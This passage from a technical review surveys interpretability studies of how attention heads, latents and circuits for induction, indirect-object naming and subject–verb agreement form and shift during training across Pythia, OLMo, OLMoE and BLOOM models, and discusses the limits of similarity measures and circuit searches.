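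Splitting of this kind can make a feature seem to form later than it did. In the larger Pythia models, the ability to repeat a list of nouns levels off near step 2,000, yet most latents for repeated sequences in Pythia-6.9B appeared after step 10,000. Some of these latents may have replaced earlier ones for the same feature, though Ge and colleagues documented the split only in the smaller model.

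Bayazit and colleagues conclude that separate features merged during the training of BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model they followed from 550 million to 341 billion tokens. At 6 billion tokens, many of the important latents responded to only one language, such as one that detected main verbs in English. At later checkpoints, more latents were shared across languages. However, a latent that fires only on the English word "that" was still important at the end of training, even though a latent that detects relative pronouns in five languages had also become important.

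Shared latents also may not represent shared grammar. Bayazit and colleagues found that pairs of languages had more of their ten most important latents in common at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially among languages with Latin script. At least seven latents in their annotations were important for both English and French almost only at the final checkpoint. Two detect punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no identified function. Many latents remained specific to Hindi, such as those for possessive markers and verb aspect. Hindi made up only about 2% of the training text, so the difference could come from the amount of data as well as from the grammar.

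## Attention heads and circuits across training and size

Latents show what information a model encodes, but not which components process it. Two checkpoints could have the same encoding of whether a noun is plural but use different attention heads to move that information to the verb. To identify those components, researchers have to intervene on them.

Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At every token position, a head gives a weight to that position and each earlier one, reads from the residual stream where the weights are high, and adds a transformed copy of what it reads to the current position. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that is enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on one task. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends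 to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token and records that B came after A.

### Finding a circuit by intervention

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), an early study of circuits over training, shows how the method works. In its main task, the model continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary, and performance is the model's score for Mary minus its score for John. In a second prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is John.

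Suppose the difference is +3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. The researchers run the first prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output it had on the second. If the difference falls to +1, this head accounts for a third of the gap between the prompts. In path patching, a refinement of this method, the replaced output reaches only chosen later components. This separates a head's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other heads. The researchers start at the prediction and work backwards through the model.

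Researchers check a whole circuit by keeping its connections intact and replacing the activations on all the others. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They estimated the importance of each connection from gradients, because testing every connection at every checkpoint would take too long.

Wang and colleagues first described the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, and the Pythia models use a similar one with three steps:

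1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that John has already occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this to steer the attention of later heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads attend to Mary and copy the name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

### When head types appear in models of different sizes

Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits for four tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, throughout their 300 billion tokens of training. In most sizes, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the name task. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period, but how quickly they developed and how strong they became varied more.

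Learning speed on the tasks did not increase steadily with model size. On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same pace as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them, so models of all sizes would learn each skill at the same point in training.

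The shared timing could also come from how the Pythia models were trained. All sizes saw the same text in the same order, and their learning rates all peaked just as these heads were forming. The checkpoints from this period are too far apart to show small differences in timing between sizes.

Larger models needed more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for one task, 0.72 for two others (including the name task) and 0.6 for the fourth. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and a correlation across six points must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the 0.9 correlation is convincing on its own. Tigges and colleagues observe that in larger models more heads take on the same role, rather than each head becoming more specialised.

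The number of available heads may matter more than the number of parameters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying a repeated sequence and for subject–verb agreement. The table gives average circuit sizes, with the copying figures calculated from the reported shares.

| Pythia model | Attention heads | Connections in the copying circuit | Share of all connections | Connections in the agreement circuit |
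|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 48 | about 410 | 31% | 30 |
| 160M | 144 | about 1,400 | 12% | 99 |
| 410M | 384 | about 3,500 | 4.4% | 133 |
| 1.0B | 128 | about 900 | 9.1% | 151 |
| 1.4B | 384 | about 2,300 | 2.8% | 386 |

The 1.0B model has few heads for its size, and its copying circuit is smaller than the 160M model's, but its agreement circuit is slightly larger than the 410M model's. The researchers also chose a separate pruning threshold for each model. For copying, moving to the next threshold changed a circuit's size two- to threefold, so small differences in the table mean little.

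### Heads that change while performance stays the same

In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series such as the days of the week, lost this function late in training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

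Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm changed when the heads did. For each of the three steps in the name task, they measured the share of the total effect that came from heads of the expected type. The shares stayed roughly level throughout training in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

The researchers classified the heads again at each checkpoint, so these measures track roles rather than individual heads. A share of 60% means that unclassified heads produce the other 40% of the effect, and their contribution could change without affecting the score. The measurements begin only once every head type is present, so they can't show whether a model used a different algorithm earlier.

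Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, examined a single task more closely, in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". The researchers measured the agreement gap *G*, the average log-probability of the verb that fits the original sentence minus that of the other verb. Two interventions on a component give its necessity and its sufficiency:

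$$\mathrm{Nec}=\frac{G_{\text{orig}}-G_{\text{avg}}}{G_{\text{orig}}},\qquad \mathrm{Suff}=\frac{G_{\text{orig}}-G_{\text{swap}}}{G_{\text{orig}}-G_{\text{other}}}$$

*G*_avg is the gap after replacing the component's activation with its average, and *G*_swap is the gap after replacing it with its activation on the sentence whose subject has the other grammatical number ("The keys to the cabinet"). *G*_other is the gap when the model reads that other sentence with no activation replaced.

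At the end of training, *G*_orig in Pythia-1B was 3.48 and *G*_other was −3.48. Averaging the output of head 7 in layer 13 reduced the gap to 1.15, so its necessity is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48, or 67%. Swapping its output brought the gap to −1.25, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25)/6.96, or 68%. By both measures, this head, one of 128 in the model, carries most of the information about number.

Pythia-1B learned the task between step 512, when it was right on fewer than 2% of sentence pairs, and step 2,000, when it was right on 99%. At that stage, two heads in layer 15 accounted for almost all of the circuit, and the head in layer 13 was not important. By step 18,000, the layer 13 head had become the most important, and it remained so, while one of the early heads provided a weaker second route.

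None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. This is a strict criterion, since replacing one head counts as a change. In Pythia-1B, only two heads mattered early on, so the third-ranked head had a negligible effect. A change in the top head is better evidence, and Yao and colleagues report that this happened often, but not in every run. These comparisons work only within a run, because head numbering within a layer is arbitrary.

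The neurons that encode whether the subject is singular or plural were more stable. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons they needed at the subject's position for at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B, the count fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. But all 21 neurons from step 18,000 were already in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in it at the end.

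The same neurons can serve different heads because they write to the residual stream, which every later head can read. Path patching confirmed that most of the important neurons worked through head 7 in layer 15 early in training and through the head in layer 13 by the end, with mixed routes in between.

### Induction heads in three architectures

The results above all come from Pythia models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia-1B with OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times the average attention it gave to other positions.

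At least three heads passed this test by 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. The OLMoE heads may have passed it earlier, since the first public checkpoint is at 20 billion. The main comparison skips from 1 to 6 billion tokens for Pythia, but a separate check found a head well above the threshold at 2 billion, which agrees with Tigges and colleagues. OLMo had only two of its three final induction heads at 10 billion tokens, so the timing shared by the Pythia sizes may not apply to other model families.

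Xu also compared the first set of induction heads in each model with the final set. Of all the heads in either set, the fraction in both was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. Pythia and OLMo reached the same value through different changes. OLMo lost no heads, so its score means that it started with one induction head and gained two. The reported changes in Pythia are consistent with five early heads, of which two stayed and three dropped out, plus one new head, which gives 2/6.

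When Pythia's three lost heads first formed, removing them from the model reduced accuracy on an artificial induction test by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training had no harmful effect. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token.

One head in OLMoE changed differently. Its attention to the correct next token fell from 156 times the average to the average, and it began to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token instead. Removing it still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points. The head now performed another step of the same computation, which an attention test for induction heads can't detect.

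Tigges and colleagues and Yao and colleagues independently found that heads change, using other methods and tasks, but only in Pythia. The rest of the comparison has much less support, since it comes from one author, covers one training run per model and relies on a method from that author's companion papers. The paper reports ten checkpoints per model in one place and eight for OLMoE in another. The claim that a head's later role determines whether it still matters depends largely on a few heads in OLMoE, tested when the model's accuracy was only about 4% to 5%.

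### How similarity scores can miss a change of heads

A similarity score can stay high when one head replaces another, because heads add their outputs to the same residual stream. Suppose a head in layer 15 adds the vector *u* after a plural subject and −*u* after a singular one. Later in training, that head stops doing this and a head in layer 13 adds the same vectors instead. If nothing else changes, the residual stream after layer 15 is the same as before, so CKA between the two checkpoints is 1 there even though the model now uses a different head. The switch could lower CKA only after layers 13 and 14.

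Even there, the change might be too small to notice. Yao and colleagues found that nearly all of the final head's effect on agreement passes through one of its 256 output dimensions. If a representation varied equally along 50 directions and training replaced one with an unrelated direction, CKA would still be 49/50, or 0.98.

Comparing the updates each layer adds, as Diehl Martinez and colleagues did for Pythia checkpoints, would be more sensitive to a move from layer 15 to layer 13. But it would miss an exact exchange between two heads in the same layer, because the layer's total update would stay the same.

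Bayat Makou and colleagues report that CKA can stay high when most connections stop carrying their normal signals. They compared each full model with the same model restricted to its copying circuit. Median CKA was at least 0.93, even though the circuit in Pythia-1.4B includes less than 3% of the connections. This is partly because the replacement activations came from prompts that differed from the originals in only 5 of 21 tokens, so many of them were probably close to the original activations.

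### How coarsely to describe "the same algorithm"

Whether an algorithm counts as persisting through training depends on how much detail its description includes. For subject–verb agreement, the model could be described as registering the subject's number, moving it to the end of the phrase and using it to choose the verb. This description is true at steps 2,000 and 143,000, but any transformer that solves the task has to do these things, so it can't distinguish one algorithm from another.

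The description of the name task is more informative, because a model could find the right name without S-inhibition heads. The same types of head persist through training, but the types differ slightly between model sizes. Larger models use duplicate-token heads in this circuit, but Pythia-160M does not.

A list of individual connections, however, can be too detailed. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this within fixed models. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, plus a mixed set, and searched for a circuit three times in each condition, using new examples each time. The search tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output.

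In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average only 39% of the connections found in either, compared with 37% for circuits from different bands. Yet a circuit worked about as well on examples from another search as on the examples used to find it. When several routes can each perform the task, small differences between examples can determine which ones the search keeps.

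The connections that appeared for only one frequency band were not specialised for it either. In the four larger models, adding them to the connections shared by all conditions helped at least 92% as much on the other conditions as on their own. Adding the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared connections lacked. Circuits for subject–verb agreement also differed in structure but worked on each other's examples.

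To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to output a token from the prompt after one cue and an answer memorised in training after another. Separate interventions showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

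This experiment varies the inputs and keeps the weights fixed, so it doesn't show that changes between checkpoints are noise from the search. The changes in Pythia-1B can't all be noise, because the early agreement heads lost most of their measured effect and removing the lost induction heads no longer mattered. But the lists of connections found at steps 2,000 and 143,000 could differ a good deal even if the model had not changed, so the comparison needs repeated searches at each checkpoint as a baseline.

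| Level of description | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Register the number, move it, choose the verb | persists, as it must while the model solves the task |
| Head types in the name task | persist once all have appeared |
| Individual heads | often change |
| Neurons that register the subject's number | mostly persist after step 8,000 |
| Individual connections | unclear without repeated searches |

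The neurons persisted longer than the heads that read from them, so a more detailed analysis doesn't always find less stability. Features may also change while neurons and head types stay stable. Bayazit and colleagues concluded that Pythia-1B moves from detecting single tokens to detecting grammatical classes. If so, the model still registers grammatical number and sends it to the verb, but it has arguably learned a different algorithm for registering it. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not look for differences of this kind, because they treated each head or feed-forward network as a single unit.
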